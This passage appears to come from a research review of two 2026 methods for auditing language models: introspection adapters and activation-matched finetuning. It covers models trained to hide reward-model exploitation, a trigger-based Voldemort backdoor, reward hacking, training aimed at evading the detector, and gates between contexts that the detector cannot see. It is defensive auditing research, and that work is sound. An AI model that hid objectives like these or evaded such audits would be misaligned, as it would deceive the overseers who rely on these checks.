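In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 versions of one base model to have known behaviours, then trained a single add-on set of weights that made each version report its own. With this add-on, AuditBench's investigator succeeded 59% of the time, about as often as with the best tool in the table, although Shenoy and colleagues give a lower figure of 53% for the next-best method. The add-on also worked on models it had not been trained on, partly because all the models shared a starting point, unlike the networks of Rajcic and Søgaard.

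A harder test used a model trained to exploit a reward model's biases while hiding that aim. With the add-on, the model disclosed 16 of 52 specific behaviours, up from two, but never disclosed that it was trying to score well with the reward model. This omission is important because a long list of behaviours could come from one shared objective or from many separate habits.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for unusual computation without guessing what it does. They take a trusted public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The resulting reference model should copy the suspect's normal processing but not a behaviour that those prompts never trigger. They then score any new prompt $x$ by how far the two models differ, summed over the layers $\ell$:

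$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left\| h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$. In one test, the suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of prompts covering a wide range of topics, and the group about Harry Potter came first, even though those prompts did not set off the behaviour. An auditor could therefore get close to a trigger without knowing it in advance. Trying to train the suspect to evade detection mostly damaged the hidden behaviour. At the strongest setting the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the behaviour then appeared on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it.

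The method also worked on a model that had learned to hack rewards in coding tasks, where the group of prompts that disclosed automatic grading criteria ranked first. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that nearly all of this model's later training had involved grading, so the score may partly reflect that training rather than a disposition to cheat. The results were only slightly better than chance for possible political censorship in a DeepSeek model. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

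Some conditional behaviours may be infeasible to detect with any available method until something triggers them. Activation matching has a different problem with a gate between coding and chat, because both contexts are too common. Almost any collection of ordinary prompts contains both, so the reference model would learn to copy the gate, and the two models would no longer differ. Developers who suspect such a gate already know which contexts to compare, and would learn more by swapping the model's internal record of one context for its record of the other.
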